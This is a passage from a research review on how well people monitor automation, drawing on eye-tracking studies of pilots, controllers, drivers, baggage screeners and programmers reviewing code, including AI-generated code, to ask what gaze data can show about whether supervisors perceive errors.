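Few studies have directly tested inattentional blindness with text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, wrote that nobody had studied it in people reading radiology reports. They gave physicians four reports to interpret and put something unexpected in one of them, either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. The same design could work with logs. Supervisors who noticed a misplaced result but missed an absurd sentence would probably be filtering the text for what seemed relevant, while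 those who missed both might not be taking in the words at all.

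## Where do people look when they supervise automation, and what do they miss?

Airline pilots leave much of the flying to an autopilot, but they still have to know what it is doing. The mode display, a narrow strip at the top of the main flight display, shows in short codes which modes are controlling the aircraft's speed, direction and height. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens examined how well pilots monitor this kind of information by recording what the pilots looked at, how they responded, and what they knew about the automation.

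### A mode that would stop the descent

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk given as the analysis was beginning, describes the set-up. The 20 pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each pilot flew a simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour, while an experimenter acted as the second pilot. The areas of interest were small enough to separate the codes for pitch, roll and throttle. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked.

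*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a test of whether pilots notice when the mode display is wrong. Three times during the flight, the researchers made the display show the wrong mode without changing how the aircraft flew. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display each time, but only one pilot, on one of the three occasions, noticed the error.

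Another event came from the way the real automation works. The pilots had to change their cruising altitude, and entering the new value switched the autopilot from one vertical navigation (VNAV) mode, VNAV PTH, to another, VNAV ALT. In the first mode, the aircraft starts its descent automatically at the planned point, but in the second it stays level unless the pilot takes an extra step.

Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots restored the right mode in time. Of the 16 who did not, nine had fixated on VNAV ALT. A trainer who checked only whether pilots had looked at the mode would therefore have missed those nine failures.

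### Did the nine pilots fail to perceive the mode or to understand it?

Some of the evidence suggests a failure of understanding. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, and they couldn't explain why. The post-flight test also revealed gaps in their knowledge of the more complex modes, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that these gaps contributed to the failures. A pilot could have read VNAV ALT correctly but not known what the mode would do.

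But a pilot who never perceived the label would have been just as surprised. Both labels start with "VNAV", and the pilots' glances at the mode display averaged only 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the main flight display. A pilot could easily read "VNAV" and miss the three letters that had changed.

A small 2001 experiment, which Sarter also reviews, makes this more plausible. Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They could often say that some mode was engaged but not which one, especially when it was a variant of VNAV. They had tended to fixate 200 to 300 milliseconds longer on the items they remembered. As with any freeze probe, though, they may have read the mode labels and then forgotten them.

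To find out why each of the nine pilots left VNAV ALT on, one would have to compare each pilot's gaze with the same pilot's test answers. A pilot who could explain VNAV ALT afterwards probably hadn't taken in the label, or had noticed it and then forgotten to act. For a pilot who couldn't explain it, the gaze record can't account for the inaction, since that pilot would have done nothing whether or not they had taken in the label. The study shows that poor understanding played a part, but it doesn't rule out failures of perception, and the nine may well have included both.

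The two explanations also overlap. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that monitoring involves making sense of a situation, not just scanning it. A pilot who doesn't know that the variants of VNAV behave differently has little reason to read the last three letters. The same could happen with AI systems, although this is an inference from aviation. Someone who glances at the status "completed with warnings" may take in only "completed", particularly if they don't know that these warnings can invalidate the result.

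### What changes when people stop controlling and start monitoring

Some people know less about a system when they only watch it, even if they look at it in much the same way. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had air traffic controllers either direct simulated traffic as usual or just monitor it, and measured their awareness with real-time probes. Controllers took longer to answer when they were only monitoring. Heavier traffic made these delays much longer, though it made no difference when they were in control. While monitoring, they also remembered the positions of fewer aircraft, but they believed their awareness was as good as when they directed traffic.

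The number and duration of fixations did not change, so the usual summaries of gaze would not have revealed the problem. Only their order changed. Controllers scanned in a less structured way when they were directing traffic, so the more orderly scan went with poorer awareness. Willems and Truitt suggest that the 30-minute scenarios may have been too short to alter well-practised eye movements. Another possible explanation is that controllers learn a lot from giving instructions, since someone who has just told an aircraft to descend doesn't need to look at it to know that it is descending.

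Pilots look less at the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) when the autopilot takes over, because flying by hand requires constant attention to it. In a 1978 study of seven airline pilots that Sarter describes, the share of looks at the instrument that guides manual flying fell from 73% to 52% when the autopilot flew the approach, and the average dwell on it fell from 1.6 to 0.8 seconds. In a 2017 study of 17 crews, pilots who used the autopilot looked less at the attitude indicator and more than twice as much at the display of their position relative to the planned course. Looking less at attitude isn't obviously worse monitoring, since the autopilot was already controlling it.

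Pilots look at the mode display more often on automated approaches than on manual ones, but still not much. They spent 2.5% of their time looking at it in the 2007 study and 4.7% in a 1999 study of Airbus crews. Pilots prefer to look at airspeed, altitude and attitude, which show directly what the aircraft is doing. This is usually sensible, but those readings don't show what the automation will do next. In the VNAV event, the altitude was correct until the aircraft should have started down.

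Airline crews have one pilot flying and one monitoring. Sarter finds that the two look at different things during take-off and when they abandon a landing. On approaches, their scanning is very similar, although the monitoring pilot spreads it more widely. A second supervisor who looks in the same places at the same times is less likely to notice what the first misses.

In cars, the effect of automation on where drivers look seems to depend on what else there is to look at. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tested 34 people in a simulator that alternated between manual and automated driving. The drivers had no other task. By the study's statistical estimates, during automated driving they looked at a tablet showing the car's status for about 1.6 times as long as when they drove themselves, and at the speedometer for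 about a third as long. (The paper's text gives the opposite result for the speedometer.) The time they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly.

By contrast, Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers could do other things while the car drove itself. These drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze to the road under automation and 75.4% when driving manually. So automation frees people to look away, but whether they do depends partly on having something more interesting to look at.

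### Do supervisors look when something changes?

The percentage of time pilots spend looking at the mode display doesn't show whether they look at it when it matters. In a 2006 simulator study by Björklund and colleagues, 418 mode changes occurred over 12 flights. Pilots looked at the display within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never checked the remaining 40%. Whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference.

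Even the 47% may overstate how often pilots respond to mode changes, because a pilot can look at the display soon after a change by coincidence. Dill and Young report in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck* that pilots who were flying looked at the mode display about once every 9.5 seconds, and those who were monitoring about once every 4.1 seconds. If looks came at random at the slower rate, at least one would fall within 10 seconds after a change 65% of the time. To show that pilots respond to mode changes, researchers have to show that they look at the display more often than usual afterwards.

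Dill and Young made that comparison with ten airline crews and more than 230 simulated approaches at NASA. Pilots looked at the mode display slightly less around mode changes than during the rest of the flight. This is evidence against a strong response, but the test was not very sensitive. The window covered the five seconds before each change as well as the five seconds after, so a 20% increase after the change would have appeared as 10%.

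Some of these flights also tested whether crews noticed another aircraft moving into their path. The navigation display showed the intruder, but no alarm sounded. In 13 of 28 flights, neither pilot mentioned the intruder while it was visible only on the display. Seven of these crews dealt with the conflict at the last moment, below 450 feet, and the other six never mentioned it. During the conflicts, at least one pilot was looking at the navigation display about 27% of the time, and looks lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds on average.

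Dill and Young interpret these cases as apparent inattentional blindness. But the area of interest they analyzed was the whole navigation display, so the pilots may never have fixated the intruder itself. Some may have seen it and thought it was a quirk of the simulator. Crews noticed nearly every aircraft that converged early, but only one of seven that turned sharply across their path. Dill and Young suggest that pilots have come to expect an alarm for anything dangerous, which would make them less likely to search for such conflicts themselves.

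*Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State* (Dill, Young and colleagues) describes a later NASA experiment that included a failure crews could identify only from small changes on the main display. The instrument that measures height above the ground failed late in the approach, and the automation held the engines at idle as if the aircraft were landing. A similar failure contributed to the crash of a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009.

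Eight of the 11 pilots who were flying looked at the mode display within five seconds, but in five flights the monitoring pilot took more than 18 seconds. Several crews waited 30 to 60 seconds before disconnecting the automation, and some asked each other what had just happened. In one flight, the pilot flying glanced at the mode display but neither pilot mentioned the new mode, and the aircraft's pitch varied widely. In another, the monitoring pilot looked after 2 seconds and kept looking for 11 seconds, and the flight was steadier. Dill and colleagues think quick recognition explains the difference, but they infer this from individual cases rather than a statistical result.

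### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their 2010 review that attention plays a central part in both automation bias and complacency. When people have several things to do, they shift attention from the automated task to their manual tasks. As long as the automation works, this causes no harm, so they have no reason to shift it back. The review found these effects in experts as well as novices, and practice did not remove them.

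People can withdraw attention without moving their eyes. In a 1997 experiment by Duley and colleagues, participants did a tracking task by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges. The researchers superimposed the gauges on the tracking display so that participants would be looking towards both at once, but participants still missed failures of the automation.

Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found something similar with automated advice in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Participants used the kind of simulated life-support system described earlier, with an aid whose diagnoses they could check. Some followed a wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check. Others opened all the readings they needed and still followed the diagnosis, even though the readings contradicted it.

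Manzey and colleagues suggest two explanations for why some people made a complete check and still followed the aid when it was wrong. They may have understood that the readings contradicted the aid but decided that the aid was more likely to be right. Or they may have opened the readings without properly taking them in, as in a looked-but-failed-to-see error. Only the second would be a failure of perception-level SA. A record of which readings people opened can't separate these explanations, because both groups would appear to have checked carefully. These experiments also produce few such cases, because each participant can be surprised by the aid's first mistake only once.

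Asking people afterwards what the readings showed could help, but their memories may be unreliable. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. About two thirds of the pilots who shut the engine down later remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

### Eyes on the obstacle

We can be much more confident that people took in what they looked at when it was a stationary car in the road ahead than when it was a mode label or a set of readings. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Trent Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in a car that steered and controlled its own speed very reliably. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond, so the driver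 had to brake or steer.

Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers expected the car to deal with the object and did not understand that they needed to act.

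Most drivers avoided the object, so there was enough time to respond. Some of the others may have assumed that the researchers would not let them crash, which would make the result less representative of ordinary roads. It still shows that people can keep their eyes on the right place, probably perceive what is there, and leave the response to the machine. A system that only checks where drivers are looking would not identify these drivers.

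### Gaze as a measure of trust

If people who trust automation monitor it less, their gaze might reveal how much they trust it. Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tested this in *Keep Your Scanner Peeled* (2016) by having 35 people do a visually demanding task in a simulator while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust tended to check on the driving less often, and people also checked less as their trust increased during the session.

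In *Introduction Matters*, Moritz Körber and colleagues (2018) found evidence that trust affects gaze. Before an automated drive, they gave 40 people information meant to either raise or lower their trust. The high-trust group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at another task. Six of them later collided with an obstacle, whereas nobody in the low-trust group did.

Other results make gaze look less dependable as a measure of trust. A 2015 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues could not confirm that drivers' horizontal gaze reflected their trust. Gaze also seems to work as a measure only when something competes for people's attention. Drivers in the study by Cai and colleagues had no other task, and they looked outside about as much under automation as when they were driving, so trust could have little effect on how much they looked outside.

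Reminders to watch the road can also make gaze a poor guide to trust. The drivers who crashed in the study by Victor and colleagues relied on the car too much, but the reminders had kept their eyes on the road, so a researcher who inferred trust from gaze would have judged them suitably cautious. Someone may also look away because the other task is absorbing, or because a reliable system needs less checking. A fall in monitoring is a good reason to ask whether a supervisor has come to trust a system too much, but answering that also requires evidence of how reliable the system is and what else the supervisor had to do.

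## What must be added to gaze data to show that something was perceived?

The counts from the six-dial experiment show how much a gaze record can contribute by itself.

| | Student responded | Student did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dial | 20,839 | 13,445 |
| Did not look | 5,208 | 13,135 |
| Total | 26,047 | 26,580 |

Students had looked at 80% of the crossings they responded to and 51% of those they didn't respond to. This gives a likelihood ratio of 80/51, or about 1.6, so a look multiplies the odds of a response (the probability that the student responded divided by the probability that they didn't) by that amount. Students had not looked at the other 20% and 49%, so not looking divides the odds by about 2.5.

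Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of critical items and the same ratios apply. A look at an item raises the probability that the supervisor noticed it to 93%, and the absence of a look lowers that probability only to 78%, so gaze this weakly linked to responses can't overturn a strong expectation that they did.

Not looking was the stronger evidence because students often looked without responding but seldom responded without looking. The relative strength of the two kinds of evidence also depends on how often people look. In the earlier illustration, people perceive 80% of the items they fixate and 5% of those they don't. If they fixate 65% of items, as the students did, looking at an item multiplies the odds that it was perceived by 3.4, and not looking divides them by 22. If they fixate only 10%, looking multiplies the odds by 28 and not looking divides them by only 2.7, because most items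 would go unperceived anyway.

A key press is also an imperfect stand-in for perception. Some presses matched a crossing by accident. Students could also see a crossing but press too late, or press once for two crossings close together, which counted as only one hit. If such errors are unrelated to where students look, they make gaze seem less informative than it is. Suppose accidental presses matched 20% of the crossings students missed, and 10% of the crossings they saw had no matching press. A look would then multiply the odds of perception by 1.9, and its absence would divide them by 5.3. These error rates are invented, but they show that the true ratios could be much stronger than the measured ones.

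### From fixation to action

Mumaw and Billman propose that researchers collect several kinds of evidence to find out whether performance broke down at fixation, awareness, understanding, projection or action. One example is the case of the Boeing 747 pilots whose autopilot had switched to VNAV ALT, the mode that would stop the descent.

An eye tracker shows whether a pilot fixated the mode label. To test awareness, researchers can listen for the pilot to say the mode aloud, or briefly hide the display and ask which mode is on. A knowledge question, such as what the aircraft does at the descent point in VNAV ALT, tests whether the pilot could have understood the label. A remark that the aircraft is going to end up too high is evidence of projection. To measure action, researchers can check whether the pilot restores the right mode. Where several actions would work, they can check the outcome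 instead, such as whether the aircraft met its planned altitude and speed.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right action may be the best single piece of evidence, since a pilot who takes it has probably completed the earlier steps. They recommend measuring those steps too, because pilots can also act out of habit or because a colleague told them to. A missing action is much less informative, because any of the steps could have failed. De Winter and colleagues add that if researchers define awareness by performance, they can't use awareness to predict performance.

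A spoken report, by contrast, is good evidence that a pilot noticed something, but a pilot who says nothing may still have noticed it. Researchers can ask crews to talk more, preferably as part of their normal duties, but having to call out every mode may make pilots look at the display more often than usual.

As with real-time probes, asking a pilot about the current mode before the descent point might lead them to fix it. Asking them to call out anything that differs from what they expected reveals less. This suits pilots, who Mumaw and Billman report usually have a strong expectation of what a display will show before they look at it. It makes sense to give the person a chance to act first, then ask this open question, then ask about the critical item, and finish with knowledge questions.

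The specific question is meant to catch the under-reporting that Nartker and colleagues described, but supervisors can also get it right by guessing. If a question has four options and 70% of supervisors answer correctly, about 60% probably knew the answer and another 10%, a quarter of the rest, guessed it.

Mumaw and Billman base their argument on earlier studies and did not test this combination of measures. The diagnoses below are also inferences. "Reported" means the person mentioned the item or answered a specific question about it, and "acted" means they took the action the item required.

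| Fixated | Reported | Acted | Most likely diagnosis | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Perceived, and probably understood | The action was routine, so a knowledge question is still useful |
| Yes | Yes | No | Perceived, but a later step failed | The person judged that no action was needed, or left it to the machine |
| Yes | No | Yes | Perceived, then forgotten | The person acted for another reason |
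| Yes | No | No | Looked but failed to see | The person perceived the item and forgot it before the question |
| No | Yes | Yes | Perceived from the corner of the eye, or learned from an alarm or a colleague | The tracker missed the look |
| No | Yes | No | Learned some other way, but a later step failed | The answer was a lucky guess |
| No | No | Yes | Acted for another reason | The person learned of the item some other way and then forgot it |
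| No | No | No | Not perceived | The tracker missed the look, and the person then forgot the item |

Each of the nine pilots who fixated VNAV ALT and left it on belongs in the second or the fourth row, and only a report from that pilot could have shown which.

### Seeded items

Critical items may turn up too rarely in ordinary work to measure how well a supervisor notices them. Airports solve this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The score is the percentage of planted threats that the screener catches.

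The number of seeded items needed depends on how precise the score must be. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for a supervisor who finds 80% of the items.

| Items found | Plausible range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% |

A ten-item test can't distinguish a supervisor who misses half of all problems from one who misses very few. A supervisor would have to find about 60 items in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of problems.

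Comparing people with one another takes even more items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication, took between 93 and 189 planted threats per screener, depending on the half-year. They recommend at least 0.8 where a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took 159 to 324 threats.

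The requirement grew because screeners' scores improved. Once the average passed 90%, most screeners were close to the maximum, so the test could hardly rank them. They may have become better at the job or just learned to recognise the stored images, and the data can't show which. Airports screen enough bags to meet the requirement, with each screener given an average of 345 planted threats every six months. An AI research supervisor given two seeded errors a week would need almost a year to reach 100, so estimates for a whole team are more realistic than scores for individuals.

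The scores do reflect how well screeners find real objects, though imperfectly. Buser and colleagues compared them with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. But screeners found only 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than of the planted images. One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of the images, and Buser and colleagues put the share that looked unrealistic at about a third. Supervisors could likewise recognize a seeded error in a log as fake, for example if its timestamp were in the wrong format.

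Hit rates also need a check on false alarms, since a screener who flagged every bag would catch every threat. The system that Buser and colleagues studied did not allow this check. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) included it. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with confirmed cancers and 50 normal ones to the regular work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result for a planted case, the system revealed that it was planted.

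The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The setting also differed, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole gap. But motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients.

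Testers face the trade-off described earlier between collecting enough data and keeping events rare. Airports plant threats partly to keep screeners expecting them, and at the airport in the study about 3% of bags contained one. That may improve detection, but the scores then come from people who know that threats are common. Evans and colleagues kept expectations low by adding cases so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the workload. As a result, each radiologist saw about eight planted cases, far too few for an individual score. At a frequency of 1%, showing one person 100 planted cases would take 10,000 cases in total. Seeding can also make people careless about real threats, because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted image may assume that it is safe.

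### Signals from the eyes and brain

When someone fixates an item but neither reports it nor acts on it, researchers would like a bodily signal that shows whether the person perceived it. Fixation duration can't show this. People sometimes look at an item for a long time without perceiving it, and *Toward FRP-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* points out that they may recognise others at a quick glance.

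Microsaccades have attracted interest because they are involuntary. Krueger, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Microsaccades Distinguish Looking From Seeing*, asked students to find differences between two pictures with and without counting in their heads. The paper reports 18 students, though its statistics imply 22. The microsaccade rate averaged 0.53 when students just looked at simple shapes and 1.09 when they searched detailed photographs. It fell from 0.96 to about 0.80 when they counted.

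These averages suggest that the rate reflects how much attention goes to a visual task, but the title claims more than the experiment tested. Krueger and colleagues did not compare items that students noticed with items they looked at but missed. The photographs also contained more fine detail, which they acknowledge could have raised the rate by itself. They counted any jump of less than 2 degrees as a microsaccade. On the log display described earlier, where a line is about half a degree high, that would include ordinary eye movements from one line to the next.

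Microsaccades are also too infrequent to judge a single look by. If the figures are per second, as is usual, a 0.3-second fixation contains one at most about a third of the time. The students had their heads in a support in front of a 1,000-hertz tracker, and Krueger and colleagues note that such trackers are rarely portable.

*EEG and Eye Tracking Signatures of Target Encoding during Structured Visual Search* (Brouwer, Hogervorst and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing individual looks, using a task that resembles watching a status dashboard. Twenty-one people watched 15 locations light up for a second each, showing either "OK" or "FA" for a failure, and then marked where the failures had been. They reported 96% of failures when this was their only task, but 73% when they also had to solve a sum played over a loudspeaker.

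Pupils were larger, on average, when people looked at failures they later didn't report. But for single looks, a computer model using pupil size distinguished reported from unreported failures only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model was equally accurate for both kinds, its prediction that a failure was missed would multiply the odds of a miss by about 1.4, raising the probability from 27%, the share of failures missed overall, to 34%. The model did not beat chance convincingly for any individual. Pupil size probably reflected how hard people were working on the sum, and on an ordinary screen it also varies with brightness.

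Brouwer and colleagues also measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. The average signal was larger about half a second after the eyes moved to a failure than after they moved to an "OK". This difference identified failures 65% of the time when people had no sum to do. But the signal was much the same for reported and unreported failures, and separated them only 52% of the time. People had probably recognised the unreported failures and then forgotten where they were.

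In an earlier experiment by Dias and colleagues, described by Brouwer and colleagues, people had to report a hard-to-recognise target as soon as they found it. When they fixated the target but didn't report it, the average brain signal looked like the one for a non-target. Together, the two results suggest that brain signals might distinguish failing to recognise an item from forgetting it. But this compares averages from two different laboratory tasks, and doesn't show the method would work for one person's look at one line of a log.

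Brouwer and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a system shows an item again if the signals indicate that the person may not remember it. This use can tolerate many errors, because a false alarm only means that the person sees an item again unnecessarily.

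## What does eye tracking show about people reading code, diffs and logs?

Supervisors of AI research mostly read text, and people read text differently from how they check instruments. A dial shows one value that someone can read at a glance, but a line of code often makes sense only together with other lines, so the reader has to go back and forth between them.

*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) found that for 51.8% of variables, reviewers looked back to the line that declared the variable when they reached its first use.

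Unlike an altimeter reading, a line of code doesn't change while someone is working, so a reader who returns to it has probably forgotten it or has just read something that makes it relevant. For the same reason, a long neglect latency doesn't mean that the reader's information is out of date. It matters more whether they looked at the line at all, and whether they returned to it after reading the lines it depends on. Because readers skim, the total time they spend on a file can't show whether they skipped the critical line.

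### Matching a look to a line

Scrolling makes it harder to say what someone looked at. An instrument stays in one place, but the same point on a screen can show line 11 at one moment and line 211 at the next. Software can work out the line as follows, rounding the result of the division down:

line = first visible line + (gaze height − top of the text) / line height

Suppose the text starts 100 pixels from the top of the screen, each line is 20 pixels high, and someone looks at a point 310 pixels down. That point is 210 pixels, or 10.5 lines, below the top of the text, so the person is looking at the eleventh visible line. This is line 11 of the file if they haven't scrolled, or line 211 if they have scrolled down 200 lines.

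Uwano and colleagues built a program called Crescent that did this by monitoring the scroll bar. Newer tools work inside the editors that programmers normally use, such as Eclipse for iTrace and the IntelliJ family for CodeGRITS. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a CodeGRITS record, which places a look of 286 milliseconds at line 26, column 12 of a file and identifies the word there and the function that contains it. Adding a line near the top of a file changes the number of every line below, so CodeGRITS also saves the file's contents whenever the person opens, closes or edits it. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) is a newer tool for recording gaze in research on AI-assisted development.

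CodeGRITS assigns a look to a particular word, even though a tracker's ordinary error can move the look to the line above or below, so these records can seem more precise than they are.

### The initial scan

Uwano and colleagues asked five graduate students to review six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one planted error, such as a loop that stopped one step too early, and the students knew there was exactly one. Each review ended when the student found the error or after five minutes. The students usually read quickly through the whole program before concentrating on particular parts, and saw 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review.

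The researchers measured this initial scan by how long a student took to look at 80% of the lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 times the average, the student needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the error. After longer scans, students found it faster than average. A careful scan may help a reviewer spot suspicious places to check. But the analysis covered only 27 reviews by five students, so one or two hasty ones could have produced the pattern.

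In *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) replicated the work and found that experts performed better and had shorter scan times than novices. A short scan can therefore be a sign of skill as well as haste, so it makes most sense to compare scan times between people with similar experience.

Other comparisons of experts and novices are also hard to turn into a rule. *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 study in which experienced programmers read more areas of the code than novices did, but in less depth, and a 2012 study in which better programmers shifted their attention less often. An expert could do both by finishing with one part before moving to the next, but someone who carelessly skims a file from top to bottom could produce much the same record.

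Uwano and colleagues also used gaze records without such rules, to help the students recall their thinking. When the students saw only the code and were asked what they had been thinking, most described general strategies. When they also saw a replay of their eye movements, they gave specific answers, and one reported not checking a loop's condition. A replay could help a supervisor explain what they skipped, although people may also invent reasons for what they see in the recording.

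### People checking AI-generated code

Tang and colleagues studied 28 people, most of them students, who checked code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers wrote prompts that would lead Copilot to make mistakes in three Java projects. In one project, for example, Copilot's code gave a lion feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the errors.

The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the errors, and the other group fixed 44.6%. Of the 14 people in the other group, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI system wrote the code. Participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments that had served as prompts, apparently to check whether the two matched. But the balance between time on code and time on comments hardly predicted who fixed the errors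 (the correlation was 0.10, which may be due to chance).

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested the effect of an AI label by itself. In their study, 32 software professionals from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Each passage was labelled for some reviewers and unlabelled for others.

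Reviewers spent longer looking at passages with the label, especially complex ones. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The average distance between successive fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter distances as a sign of thorough reading and conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

That conclusion depends on a questionable measure. If someone reads a passage twice in the same way, the average distance stays the same, but they may still notice an error the second time. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file but did not score whether reviewers found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped. The label also highlighted the passage on the screen and displayed the supposed prompt, either of which could have attracted attention.

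The interviews suggest that the 14 reviewers who used the prompt did so in different ways. Some treated it as a requirement and repeatedly compared it with the code. Others treated it as documentation and read it first, then moved on to the code. A reviewer who looks at the prompt only once has therefore not necessarily neglected it.

Other labels can also change how people look at code without changing what they decide. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 37 students reviewed six patches (small changes that fix a bug) in a large Java project. Labelling a patch as high priority made students put more visual effort into it but did not affect whether they accepted it. Parts of the paper's method section describe a different experiment, so its details may be unreliable.

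Researchers have also started to study the moment when AI-generated code first appears. *An Eye for AI* (2026) recorded the gaze of 35 professional and student developers while they programmed with AI suggestions. This task differs from reviewing finished work because the developer already has a plan for the code. All these studies concern code, and people may read AI-written reports or data analyses differently.

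### Looking at a faulty line and passing it

The best evidence on missed errors comes from human-written code. Smith and colleagues gave 21 programmers, 20 of them students, bug reports from three real C projects and asked them to find the faulty lines by reading. The programmers had up to 30 minutes per bug and gave the correct location in about 18% of attempts, or about 38% counting nearly correct answers.

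Programmers often fixated a faulty line even in unsuccessful attempts. The table compares attempts that scored well for location with those that scored badly. The re-reading rate is the percentage of fixations that fell on words or symbols the person fixated more than once.

| Average per attempt | Unsuccessful | Successful | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations on code | 820 | 888 | 0.39 |
| Fixation duration | 437 ms | 432 ms | 0.50 |
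| Different lines read | 183 | 162 | 0.18 |
| Re-reading rate | 50.7% | 58.6% | 0.003 |
| Distance between fixations | 137 pixels | 126 pixels | 0.0004 |

Successful programmers re-read more and made shorter jumps than unsuccessful ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. If the values follow normal curves, a randomly chosen successful attempt would have a higher re-reading rate than an unsuccessful one about 66% of the time and shorter jumps about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

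Re-reading may also be a result of finding the bug, since someone who recognises a faulty line may return to it to check it and write down its number. In one successful attempt, the programmer looked at the faulty line several times, read other code, and then returned to the line before reporting it. To use re-reading as a warning sign, researchers would have to show that successful and unsuccessful attempts differ in re-reading even before programmers find the bug. Smith and colleagues also note that the stronger programmers contributed more of the successful attempts, so the differences may partly reflect general skill.

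Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, tracked the gaze of 30 students looking for errors in three short Java programs. Maps of where they looked were very similar for students who answered correctly and those who didn't, though the differences were statistically significant for two of the programs. But the test statistics suggest that Lopez compared 400 squares of the screen, not individual students, so the result doesn't show that gaze could identify a student who missed the error.

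| Study | Participants | Errors | Did gaze separate people who found the error from those who didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uwano and colleagues | 5 graduate students | Planted | It predicted how quickly they found it |
| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Made by Copilot in response to chosen prompts | Hardly |
| Smith and colleagues | 21, mostly students | Real | Partly, through re-reading and shorter jumps |
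| Lopez | 30 students | In the exercises | Not clearly |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 professionals | Planted | Not tested |

None of these studies reports how often reviewers fixated a faulty line and still passed it. Smith and colleagues show the percentage of fixations on faulty lines for each attempt, but give no overall rate. They have released their data, so other researchers could calculate one.

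Such a rate would depend on what counts as a look. Uwano and colleagues counted pauses of at least 50 milliseconds, Smith and colleagues at least 80, and Tang and colleagues at least 200. A pause of 150 milliseconds on a faulty line would count as a look in the first two studies but not in the third.

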